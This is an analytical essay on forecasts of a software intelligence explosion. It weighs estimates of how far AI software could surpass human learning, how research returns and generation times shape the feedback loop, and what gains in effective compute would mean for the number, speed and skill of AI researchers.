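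There are two more reasons for doubt. First, the best ratio of data to parameters varies even among language models. Nesov uses 240 tokens per active parameter for models that activate only a thirtieth of their parameters on each token, and brains also use few of their neurons at any moment. Second, the brain may learn from so little data because it has so many synapses. In that case, a smaller brain would lose the ability that makes human learning worth copying.

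Even if the gain is real, AI developers would need the extra data to get it. Nesov expects that the largest model of 2028 could use about 4.5 times as much text as it will have, and the largest of 2031 about 15 times as much. AI researchers would have to produce the missing text themselves.

### How much the seven gains overlap

The gains from better data and from the right balance of data and parameters are two of the largest, and they multiply. This is because if data became 300 times as informative, a learner of any size would need 1/300 as many tokens to reach a given loss.

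Other items are harder to separate. Good teaching material is already relevant, so the gain from better data probably includes some of the gain from relevance. Some people may learn faster because their brains use slightly better learning rules, in which case combining the best of human variation would include some of the gain from better rules, which Forethought counts separately. Better rules also overlap with freedom from physical constraints, since the main constraint in question is that synapses can only adjust themselves locally. Better coordination makes a team more productive after training, but does not make its members learn more efficiently.

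If we drop relevance, human variation, learning rules and coordination from the list, because the other items cover them or they don't belong, the total is 2 to 9.5 OOMs. The upper end is close to the 10 that Forethought chose. The lower end is half of Forethought's 4, because Forethought allowed for overlap only at the upper end.

Weight sharing may also overlap with the undertraining estimate. A network that shares weights trains each one on many examples at once, so it gets more data per parameter. Brain regions that cannot share weights may store many copies of what they learn. The brain would then have fewer independent parameters than synapses and be less undertrained than the formula suggests.

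Today's AI systems already have several of the advantages on the list. They share weights, adjust every part of a network at once, and train on far more text than anyone could read. Forethought still expects the first fully automating system to need 10,000 times as much computation as a person. If the machine's advantages help at all, the brain's own advantages must be worth more than four OOMs. Adding the two sets of gains together assumes that one system could have both. Nobody knows whether it could, and the trade-off between synapses and data is one reason to think that some of the gains might exclude each other.

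### Estimates of 11 and 13 orders of magnitude

Catching up with human learning (2 to 6 OOMs) and going beyond it (4 to 10 OOMs) add up to Forethought's total of 6 to 16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11. An earlier Forethought paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gives a higher total of 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 13.

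The two estimates are not independent, because both use Davidson's list of gains beyond the brain. The earlier one used an upper end of 12, the sum before it was corrected, and did not reduce it for overlap. It also started from a larger training run, because Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. That implies 10^29 operations and a gap of five OOMs to human learning.

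OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which cannot have used 10^29 operations. Even the Microsoft site that Lee describes, at the capacity expected at the end of 2027, would need almost two years to perform that many. If GPT-6 used about as much as Nesov's largest run of 2026, the gap is about three OOMs, and the earlier method also gives a midpoint of 11. This agreement is only weak evidence that 11 is right, because both estimates get most of their total from the same list.

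Both estimates measure gains in ability from a training run of fixed size. Software can also improve by reaching the same ability with less compute, but this has a hard limit, because no method could train a system as able as a person using only as much computation as GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. Forethought therefore expects much less room for this kind of improvement.

This distinction causes a problem for the first step. People can reach expert ability with 10^24 operations, which is a saving in computation at fixed ability. To count it as four OOMs of progress towards superhuman AI, Forethought has to assume that a learner as efficient as a person would keep improving given 10,000 lifetimes' worth of computation. Human lives are too short to test this assumption.

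Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude (OOMs) in three years, and found no larger gain that it was confident in. Forethought gives this as a reason to doubt a ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs away. After a reader pointed out that these were savings at fixed ability, Davidson agreed that they were weaker evidence against a high ceiling than he had thought. He knew of no data on gains in ability at fixed compute. Researchers could collect some by training the best model they can on GPT-2's compute, then working out how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it.

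### The argument that the brain is already near its limits

Cannell argues that a brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, a surface small enough to need careful cooling, and about ten billion experiences to learn from. If brains are close to the practical limits, he writes, AI that matches them will have used up most of the available improvement, and progress will be slower afterwards.

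Cannell's evidence on learning comes from AI systems that have matched people at particular tasks. He calculates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed only about 40,000 games of Go to match human champions, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years of training. But he made an arithmetic error. The 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each that he cites come to 400 million positions, not 4 million, or about 4 million games at his rate of 100 positions per game. Carlsmith gives about 5 million games for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. A person therefore learns far more from each game. People also learn more from each imagined move, since Cannell estimates that such programs examine at least ten times as many per turn. He also estimated that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. He finds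 no sign that brains learn inefficiently, and thinks AI can still learn from them.

Cannell's estimate supports Forethought's first step. He estimated that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 graphics chips in a month or less. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, a month of training comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to Forethought's figure for a lifetime. The dispute is therefore about the further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Without them, the ceiling would be two to six years of progress beyond full automation, and a tenfold-longer explosion would be impossible however high r was.

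Cannell's three conditions are compatible with both views, though. Forethought's largest gain comes from giving a learner more than ten billion experiences, which one of his conditions rules out. He also excludes methods that people invent and pass on, such as new theories and algorithms. One comment on *Brain Efficiency* described efficiency as a fraction, so a brain could be the best possible design for one denominator, such as energy, and very wasteful for another. AI developers can supply much more energy than a body can.

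Cannell and Davidson disagree about how close the brain is to the physical limits on energy efficiency. Cannell puts it within about a factor of ten of the practical limits for its size, while Davidson's rough calculation leaves almost six orders of magnitude. Davidson uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, while Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10^19 if each operation erased ten bits. The difference between the estimates comes mostly from the energy needed for one multiplication. Cannell assumes that a precise one in a synapse-like device needs about 100,000 charged particles, each with enough energy to stand out from thermal noise.

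Other physicists doubt that the brain is near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that nerves spend far more energy on a simple signal, such as one to kick a leg, than Landauer's limit requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert also expects neurons to be very far from the limit, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit. But Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, may already be at or near their physical limit.

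The essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that some of Cannell's limits are engineering difficulties. For example, he dismisses superconducting wires as impractical, but no law of physics forbids them, and future inventors might find a way to use them.

Landauer's limit doesn't settle how much software can improve, because it restricts the number of operations per joule, which depends on the chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same. The ceiling on software progress depends on how much a system can learn from each operation, and no known physical law usefully bounds that. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* accepted nearly all of Cannell's physics but thought it was not enough to show that superintelligence would not improve itself rapidly.

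### The argument that the range is too narrow

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Forethought's paper, did not think a ceiling 14 OOMs beyond the brain was especially high. The ceiling describes what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, and he knew of no good reference points for that. He noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted he had picked a favourable case.

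Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the gains in question start from the brain. By his figures, today's chips are still slightly less energy-efficient than brains, so he used the energy limit as a reference point instead. That limit is six OOMs beyond the brain, less than half of 14. The comparison is only an analogy, for the same reason that Cannell's energy argument is weak evidence about software.

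Finnveden's objection applies much more to the top of the range than to the bottom. If each upper limit is a guess about the best anyone could ever do, there is little reason it couldn't be ten times higher, and seven such increases would add seven OOMs to the total. Forethought concedes that some factors, such as physical constraints and better learning rules, could plausibly exceed its upper estimates. Low values need more specific reasons, such as real overlap between the gains or a brain that is close to optimal. The evidence therefore supports a ceiling at least a few OOMs away better than it supports any particular maximum.

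### Evolution, culture and the body

A further objection is that a lifetime is the wrong thing to measure. A newborn's brain already contains a plan for its wiring and rules for learning, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. The figure of 10^24 leaves out that search.

The comparison is fairer than it looks, because the 10^28 figure also leaves out a search. It counts the training of the final system but not the years of experiments that led researchers to the method. The genome's 10^9 bits also limit how much knowledge evolution could have passed on, so people must learn most of what they know within a lifetime. A model with ten trillion parameters, Nesov's estimate for the largest model of 2026, contains tens of thousands of times as much information as the genome.

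The difference is that AI researchers still have to do the search that evolution has finished. Human learning shows that a short set of instructions can produce an efficient learner, but not how many experiments it would take to find one. If it took many large experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips might run out of improvements it had enough compute to find long before its software matched human learning. The objection is therefore more about r, the return to each doubling of research effort, than about how high the ceiling is.

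Culture also complicates the comparison. A person becomes an AI researcher in 30 years by learning what millions of other people discovered, and someone raised without books or teachers would not get there. This hardly affects the comparison up to the level of human experts, because AI systems learn from the same written record. Beyond that level there is no record to learn from, so a system with 10,000 lifetimes' worth of computation would have to discover most of what it learned. People have needed many generations and many experiments to make their discoveries.

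Learning in a body may also give people better data. A child chooses what to look at, acts and sees the result. Cannell suggests that language models need so many words partly because they try to learn what words mean without first learning about the world by seeing and acting in it. If so, part of the four-OOM gap comes from the data people receive, not from how their brains process it. AI systems could close that part only by collecting similar experience, in simulations or with robots, and robots work no faster when the software improves. But people who are blind from birth receive far fewer bits than Cannell's count and still become experts, so the quantity of sensory data cannot explain much of the gap.

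Finally, a typical lifetime does not produce an AI researcher good enough for a leading company. If one person in 10,000 could reach that standard, and nobody could tell in advance which one, producing one such researcher would take 10^28 operations. Forethought assumes the same number for its first fully automating system, so there would be no gap between the two. However, a company needs only one success, since it can copy a trained system as often as its chips allow. It could also stop the less promising attempts early, as schools and employers do, so it would need much less computation than 10,000 full lifetimes.

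## How the loop slows down and how sensitive the forecasts are

A software intelligence explosion can stall well before it reaches the ceiling on software progress. In the median run of Forethought's simulation, progress returns to its pre-explosion pace a little over halfway to the ceiling. Where an explosion stalls depends on how quickly the feedback loop weakens along the way, and forecasters have mostly had to assume that rate.

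### If returns never fall

In the simplest calculation, Chan and colleagues leave out the slowdown and estimate that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

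For software to improve ten times as fast, it has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so all nine take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is about 500 times as efficient as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If the doublings continued in the same way, infinitely many of them would fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The pace in the equation therefore becomes infinite only about two months after it reaches ten times today's. Anyone who accepts the tenfold speed-up needs a reason to think that returns will hold steady through a 500-fold gain and then fall.

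The 17-month figure also depends on an unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means that a team twice the size makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But λ is supposed to account for duplicated work, and Ord's statement of the law limits it to 1 or less. If λ were 0.6, as Forethought assumes, and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

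In two of the three branches, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow from the start. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here. The forecast durations could also be too long, because the calculation begins at today's pace. An eightfold jump at full automation, Forethought's median estimate, would divide every duration by eight and shorten the 17 months to about two.

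### Returns that fall in a straight line

Forethought lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so that after s doublings out of the N that separate software from its ceiling:

r = r₀(1 − s/N)

Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, which happens when s/N = 1 − 1/r₀. The pace at that point follows from adding up the effects of the individual doublings. Each one multiplies the pace by 2^(p − p/r), where p is the gain from extra labour and p/r is the loss from ideas getting harder to find. Over s doublings, the gains add up to ps. The losses add up to roughly −(pN/r₀) ln(1 − s/N), which is positive because the logarithm is negative. The pace, as a multiple of the pace just after full automation, is therefore:

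2^(p[s + (N/r₀) ln(1 − s/N)])

The logarithm is small at first, but it falls without limit as s approaches N, so the pace always drops to zero at the ceiling. Setting s to N(1 − 1/r₀) gives the highest pace:

2^(pN[1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀])

N is 88 for the median ceiling, which is 11 years of progress away. In Forethought's range, N is 48 for the nearest ceiling, at 6 years, and 128 for the most distant, at 16 years.

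The table gives the highest pace for p = 0.3:

| r at full automation | Share of the distance covered when acceleration ends | Highest pace ÷ starting pace, ceiling 6 years away | Ceiling 11 years away | Ceiling 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 2.7 | 6.2 | 14 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 8.9 | 55 | 340 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 39 | 820 | 17,000 |

The formula treats the program's separate steps as continuous, which makes these figures up to about 8% too low. They are also multiples of a pace that full automation has already raised. With the median speed-up of 8, r at 3.6 and the ceiling 11 years away, research labour would double about every 20 minutes at the peak.

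A nearer ceiling hardly matters if r starts at 1.2, because the loop never gains much speed. If r starts at 3.6, moving the ceiling from 16 years away to 6 cuts the peak pace by a factor of more than 400. The formula contains p and N only as a product, so doubling either one squares the peak, measured as a multiple of the starting pace. At an r of 2.4, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the peak from 55 to about 3,000.

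Progress continues after the peak. The pace falls back to its starting level once software has covered a share u of the distance to the ceiling, where:

u = 1 − e^(−r₀u)

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate what share of a population an epidemic will infect if each early case infects r₀ other people. An epidemic also slows down, because it runs out of people to infect. The solution is 31% for an r₀ of 1.2, 69% for 1.7, 88% for 2.4 and 97% for 3.6. If r₀ is 1 or less, the pace never rises above its starting level.

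### Which input matters most

Even after the pace has fallen back to its starting level, it is still faster than before full automation. A reasonable measure of the size of an explosion is the progress it makes before the pace falls all the way back to what it was before full automation. The next table changes one input at a time across Forethought's range and keeps the others at their medians:

| Input | Range | Highest pace (before full automation = 1) | Years of progress before the old pace returns |
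|---|---|---|---|
| All at their medians | | 11 | 6.1 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 2.7 to 43 | 4.8 to 6.9 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 to 3.6 | 8 to 7,000 | 0.8 to 10.8 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 to 16 | 9 to 12 | 3.9 to 8.1 |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 9 to 14 | 7.2 to 5.2 |

The value of r matters by far the most. Only r can turn a long explosion into one that yields less than a year of progress, or raise the pace to thousands of times normal. The initial speed-up matters nearly as much for progress in the first year, which ranges from 1.1 to 6.7 years' worth, but much less for the total. A company that starts four times as fast reaches the same point in a quarter of the time, then makes only a little more progress before its pace returns to normal.

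The ceiling matters more when r starts high. If r starts at 0.4, the explosion yields about 0.8 years of progress whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 years away. If r starts at 3.6, software gets nearly all the way to the ceiling, so the explosion yields 5.9 years of progress with the nearer ceiling and 15.6 with the farther one. The dispute over how far a learning system could surpass the brain therefore matters mainly to people who expect r to start well above 1.

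A higher p makes the peak higher but the total smaller, because the simulation keeps r fixed when p changes. Since r is p/β, a higher p comes with a higher β, so ideas also get harder to find more quickly. Progress speeds up more sharply while r is above 1 and slows more sharply afterwards.

The same formula changes the result of Chan and colleagues' calculation. Their equation measures software by training efficiency, so a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away is about 37 doublings away. If their r of 1.39 fell in a straight line to zero over that distance, acceleration would end after about ten doublings, when progress was 4.6 times as fast as at the start. With the ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away, the most distant in Forethought's range, progress would peak at 9.2 times its starting speed. The tenfold speed-up would never happen, although the first few doublings would look almost the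 same in both versions of the calculation.

### Returns that hold up or collapse

Nobody has shown that returns fall in a straight line. Forethought expects them to fall because further progress in most other fields takes a larger increase in effort than it has in software, and software may become more like those fields over time. That reasoning doesn't determine the shape of the decline, and Forethought concedes that returns might barely fall until software is close to the ceiling, or collapse long before then.

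Suppose first that r stays at 1.2 until one year of progress remains, then falls to zero. Each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. The first 80 take about ten months and the last eight take about a week, so software reaches the ceiling within a year. For an early collapse, suppose that r stays at 1.2 for two years of progress and then drops to 0.3, roughly the value that Ho and Whitfill's figures imply when labour grows and compute does not. All other inputs stay at their medians:

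| How r changes from its starting value of 1.2 | Highest pace (before full automation = 1) | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in a straight line to zero | 11 | 4.4 |
| Stays at 1.2 until one year of progress remains | 130 | 11 |
| Stays at 1.2 for two years of progress, then drops to 0.3 | 14 | 2.8 |

In the last case, the pace returns to normal after about nine months. With Forethought's median inputs, the steady case produces one of the very large explosions to which Forethought gives about a 20% chance, while the early collapse produces an explosion below Forethought's three-year mark. Changing the shape of the decline therefore matters about as much as doubling or halving r.

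Present measurements aren't precise enough to distinguish these shapes. Over the first two years of progress, the straight line lowers r only from 1.2 to 0.98, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate of r. Much of the explosion would be over by the time the difference became clear.

Ord adds that the ordinary growth law cannot produce a ceiling by itself. Its diminishing returns are a fixed power of the level of software, so progress may slow down but never stops completely. A ceiling needs a further term that is negligible at first and dominates later. One simple version starts from any growth rule f(A), where A is AI capability, and subtracts a correction:

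dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

K is a large constant. The correction is tiny while f(A) is much smaller than K, and growth stops when the two are equal.

Ord also describes several obstacles that might stop growth. The best possible neural network could be far worse than the best possible program for the same chips. Training data might lack information about some skills, particularly knowledge that people don't put into words, so even a very intelligent system could be unable to learn them. The process might also become too large and complex to keep improving, or stall because of limitations in the AI system that began it. These obstacles could stop an explosion well below Forethought's ceiling, an estimate of the best that software could ever do, so two explosions could end at quite different levels.

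### A minimum time for each trip round the loop

The formulas above treat progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume steps up at that interval. Each step in AI research could take months, and this generation time affects what kinds of growth are possible.

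Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a given date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and capability stays finite however large the improvement per generation.

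If generation times shrink slightly faster than 1/n, as 1/n^1.01, even improvements that shrink as 1/n would add up to infinite progress in a finite time. The infinity therefore comes almost entirely from shorter generations, not from larger improvements.

Forethought's simulation includes doubling times but not generation times, and the two can behave very differently. Suppose a company releases a new system every month, and each one improves on the last by a larger factor. Then the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Progress accelerates faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord concludes that if research works this way, this kind of growth is the normal case.

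Ord expects generation times to have a minimum because the shortest loops, such as an AI system rewriting the tools around itself within seconds, involve only a small part of what makes a system better at research. These loops would probably run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Better training takes months, and developing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

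If each trip also multiplies capability by a constant factor, an explosion passes through several phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the usual pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten each trip, so the growth rate rises.
3. Trips reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at a much faster rate.
4. Software approaches its ceiling, and growth levels off.

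So the pace could stop rising while software still has plenty of room to improve. If labour could double no faster than once a week, for example, software would still make 6.5 years of progress every year in the third phase.

To gain three years of progress in one year, labour has to double 24 times, or about every 15 days. Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings, or one every four and a half days. The generation time determines how large each improvement has to be:

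| Time per generation | Gain in labour per generation for 3 years of progress in a year | Gain in labour per generation for 10 years of progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.4-fold | 2.9-fold |
| One month | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| Three months | 64-fold | 1-million-fold |

If a new system were developed every three months, software improvements alone would have to multiply effective compute by about six with each system in the smaller explosion, and by about 300 in the larger one. A sixfold gain would be large but imaginable, while a 300-fold gain every three months would be unprecedented in AI.

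Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress, and find it unclear how far either method could go. Forethought accounts for today's training times in its estimate of the initial speed-up, but even its variant with retraining sets no minimum training time.

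A minimum doubling time would barely affect Forethought's median run, because its fastest doubling takes between eight and nine days. But if r starts at 2.4 and the other inputs are at their medians, ten years of progress take about five and a half months with no minimum, six and a half months with a minimum of a day, and about 19 months with a minimum of a week. A one-week minimum would therefore prevent such runs from making ten years of progress in one year. Forethought's estimate of about 60% for three years of progress is much less sensitive to a minimum than its 20% for ten.

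Ord also warns against reading too much into early acceleration. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is always finite, though many people would conclude from the first three months that capability was heading for infinity. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the loop's whole course, so measuring a limited stretch can't settle it. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but Ord thinks forecasters should also watch how r changes and how far generation times can fall.

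### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to another part of the growth law in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*: the assumption that a large enough team can make research go arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would make research about 250,000 times as fast if labour were the only input.

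Trammell gives the example of trying to increase a robot factory's output. No number of today's engineers could double it within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first. He calls such tools parallelization technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents, such as Anthropic's, is one example. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the available labour and the amount of labour this technology can put to use.

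He thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers far faster than the tools for organising them improve. He distinguishes three outcomes. If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecast stands. If they improve more slowly, but still fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

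The growth law can include this with one more number, m. Suppose each doubling of software multiplies the labour a company can use at once by 2^m, where m is 1 or less. The loop's returns are then r × m, and progress accelerates only if this product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues reached the same condition by asking how much research effort better software adds. At Forethought's central r of 1.2, m must be above 0.83, so each doubling of software must raise usable labour by at least 78%. If r is 2.4, about 34% is enough.

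In the extreme case, usable labour stops growing as soon as full automation arrives. With Forethought's central β of 0.25, each doubling of software would then take 19% longer than the last. An initial eightfold speed-up would be gone after 12 doublings, which amount to a year and a half of progress and would take about 14 months. The first year would bring 1.4 years of progress instead of 4.4. Acceleration adds little to Forethought's median run, but that run still needs a growing supply of labour to keep up its pace.

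This case is too pessimistic if AI systems also become more capable, because a limit on numbers does not limit how good each researcher is. Trammell lists better research taste among the ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. He also expects that developers could eventually make AI systems' thinking more varied than people's. Today's copies of one system share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Davidson expects most of the gains in Forethought's model to come from greater capability, so he and Trammell disagree less than their equations imply.

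Copies of an AI system are also easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code, experiment logs and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-off jump in the number of researchers a company can use, probably with full automation. His limit is therefore a stronger objection to a long acceleration than to a large initial speed-up.

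Experiments can also only be sped up so far, because many of their computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't make any single experiment shorter. Trammell says that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten these sequences of computations. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so any time savings would have to come from algorithms that need fewer sequential steps. If these savings are small, the sequences set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes.

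Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still produce an explosion, and he does not claim that any of this will delay it. But he thinks that measurements of r alone cannot show whether or when it will happen. Researchers have hardly studied how well AI research can be divided up. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what size extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. They would also give Forethought some evidence about p, which it currently sets by judgement.

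## What a thousandfold or millionfold gain means in ability

A forecast in effective compute doesn't specify what the AI systems at the end of an explosion could do. Forethought puts the chance of a thousandfold gain, or three years of progress, within a year at about 60%. Greenblatt's median for the first year after full automation is a millionfold gain. That is about five years of progress by his estimate that effective compute has recently grown 15-fold a year, and six by Forethought's estimate of tenfold. To translate such numbers into ability, a forecaster has to guess how an AI company would use the gain and how much better its systems would become.

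### Copies, speed and judgement

With better software, a company can run more copies of an AI system, make each copy think faster, or train a more capable system with better judgement. In June 2025, Greenblatt proposed a mix of the three in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, where each tenfold gain in effective compute gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Above the best person, the scale uses imaginary competitors, so a tenfold improvement on the world's best engineer is the best engineer from ten Earths.

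| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Copies × speed | Improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 20 |
| Thousandfold | 27 | 2 | 53 | 8,000 |
| Millionfold | 729 | 3.8 | 2,800 | 64 million |

Greenblatt rounds the last row to 1,000 times the copies, 4 times the speed and eight orders of magnitude in rank. He calls the conversion speculative. He doesn't put the whole gain into ability, partly because some work benefits more from extra workers than from more capable ones. A company that trains several generations of AI within a year also needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models.

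Greenblatt guesses that a company that has just automated its research could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth best AI researcher in the world. The 50 combines a factor of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching to a cheaper model when the work allows it, rounded down from 60. After a millionfold gain, the company would have 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, doing as much thinking as four billion people, all of it well above the best human level. He expects such a workforce to outcompete the whole world at any work limited by thinking. He gives it about a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year as much as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing would, though he is very uncertain.

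The mix depends on how quickly running costs fall. Forethought reasons that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of the same ability two to four times cheaper to run. A company that used a millionfold gain only to run more copies could therefore run between a thousand and a million times as many, all of the same ability. At the low end, the copies in Greenblatt's mix would use up the whole gain, leaving nothing for better judgement. He therefore has to assume running costs fall faster than that, which is plausible if many discoveries make AI cheaper without making it more capable.

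### From 30,000 experts to 30 million superhuman researchers

Forethought applies the rounded conversion to a company with 1,000 researchers. At full automation, it has 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a millionfold gain, it has 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The total amount of thinking rises from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion. Each system would also be about three times as far above the top expert as the top expert is above the median expert.

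This last claim rests on two estimates. The eight orders of magnitude in rank come from Greenblatt. Forethought assumes that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so moving from the median to the top takes three orders of magnitude. Eight divided by three is 2.7, which Forethought rounds to three. If the median employee were only the 10,000th best, the answer would be two.

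The answer also falls to two if the company starts with ASARA as Forethought defines it. ASARA matches the company's average researcher, and Forethought guesses that the best person ranks about 100 times higher. Catching up with that person would take two of the eight orders of magnitude, leaving six, or two steps of three. Two steps above the best person is exactly how the AI 2027 forecasters define a superintelligent AI researcher.

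A thousandfold gain improves rank by only 3.9 orders of magnitude. A system that starts at ASARA would end up about 0.6 of a step above the best person. The explosion that Forethought considers likely would therefore leave this company with about 800,000 AI researchers, each slightly better than the best person, unless it produced well over three years of progress.

Going "three times as far" can mean becoming much more than three times as good. In the small survey that Davidson cites, researchers guessed that raising everyone at an AI company to the level of its best person would make progress six times as fast. If each further step of the same size multiplied the speed of progress by six again, 2.7 steps would make progress about 120 times as fast, not counting any extra copies or speed.

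The same guess gives a rough check on Forethought's simulation. The simulation treats each tenfold gain in effective compute as equivalent to a hundred times as many copies, which on its central values makes research about four times as fast. In Greenblatt's mix, a tenfold gain gives three times as many copies, which make research 1.4 times as fast, and the extra speed multiplies that by 1.1. The 20-fold improvement in rank is 0.43 of the step from median to best, so it contributes a factor of 6^0.43, or 2.2. The three factors multiply to 3.4, surprisingly close to four. Over six orders of magnitude, though, the gap widens, and research becomes about 1,500 times as fast in Greenblatt's mix, against 4,000 times in the simulation.

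Greenblatt made another, lower guess in a discussion of an article he wrote with Mallen. He estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the output of AI labour as much as making the workers 2^1.1 times as fast. He also assumed that doubling the number of workers makes a team only about 1.6 times as fast, so doubling efficiency is equivalent to having roughly three times as many copies, compared with four in Forethought's estimate. A tenfold efficiency gain is then equivalent to 37 times as many copies instead of a hundred. He had no principled way to estimate the exponent, but was fairly confident that it isn't much below 1.

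### Standard deviations above the best person

Greenblatt suspects that ranks understate progress beyond the human range. His example is Go, where the best program that anyone could train today with 10^25 operations might be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. He thinks this program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, whereas the rank scale implies that some very lucky Earth might still produce a person who could compete with it.

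He prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, assuming skill within a profession is normally distributed. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best member. Someone six above would be the best across 500 Earths, and someone seven above would be the best across 400,000. Each additional standard deviation reduces the number of people at that level by a larger factor than the one before.

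Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, on top of the extra copies and speed. In most research fields, he expects AI systems to start about one standard deviation below the best person. A thousandfold gain would then put them about two and a half above that person, and a millionfold gain, which adds 7.2, about six above. Six above would match the best person from more than 10^21 Earths, whereas the rank scale gives a million Earths for the same gain. Human variation probably runs out at seven to nine standard deviations above the median, and a millionfold gain implies eleven, so the comparison with people extends a trend beyond anyone who could exist.

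The figure of 1.2 comes from very different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Standard deviations per order of magnitude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school and university entrance exams | About 1 | Gains ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 between exams, and the compute gap is uncertain |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | The tenfold steps may cover only the compute for practising tasks |
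| Brain size and IQ in people | 3 to 6 | Larger brains may differ in other ways, such as having denser connections |
| AlphaGo Zero, measured during one training run | 2 to 4 | Go programs took longer than this to cross the human range |

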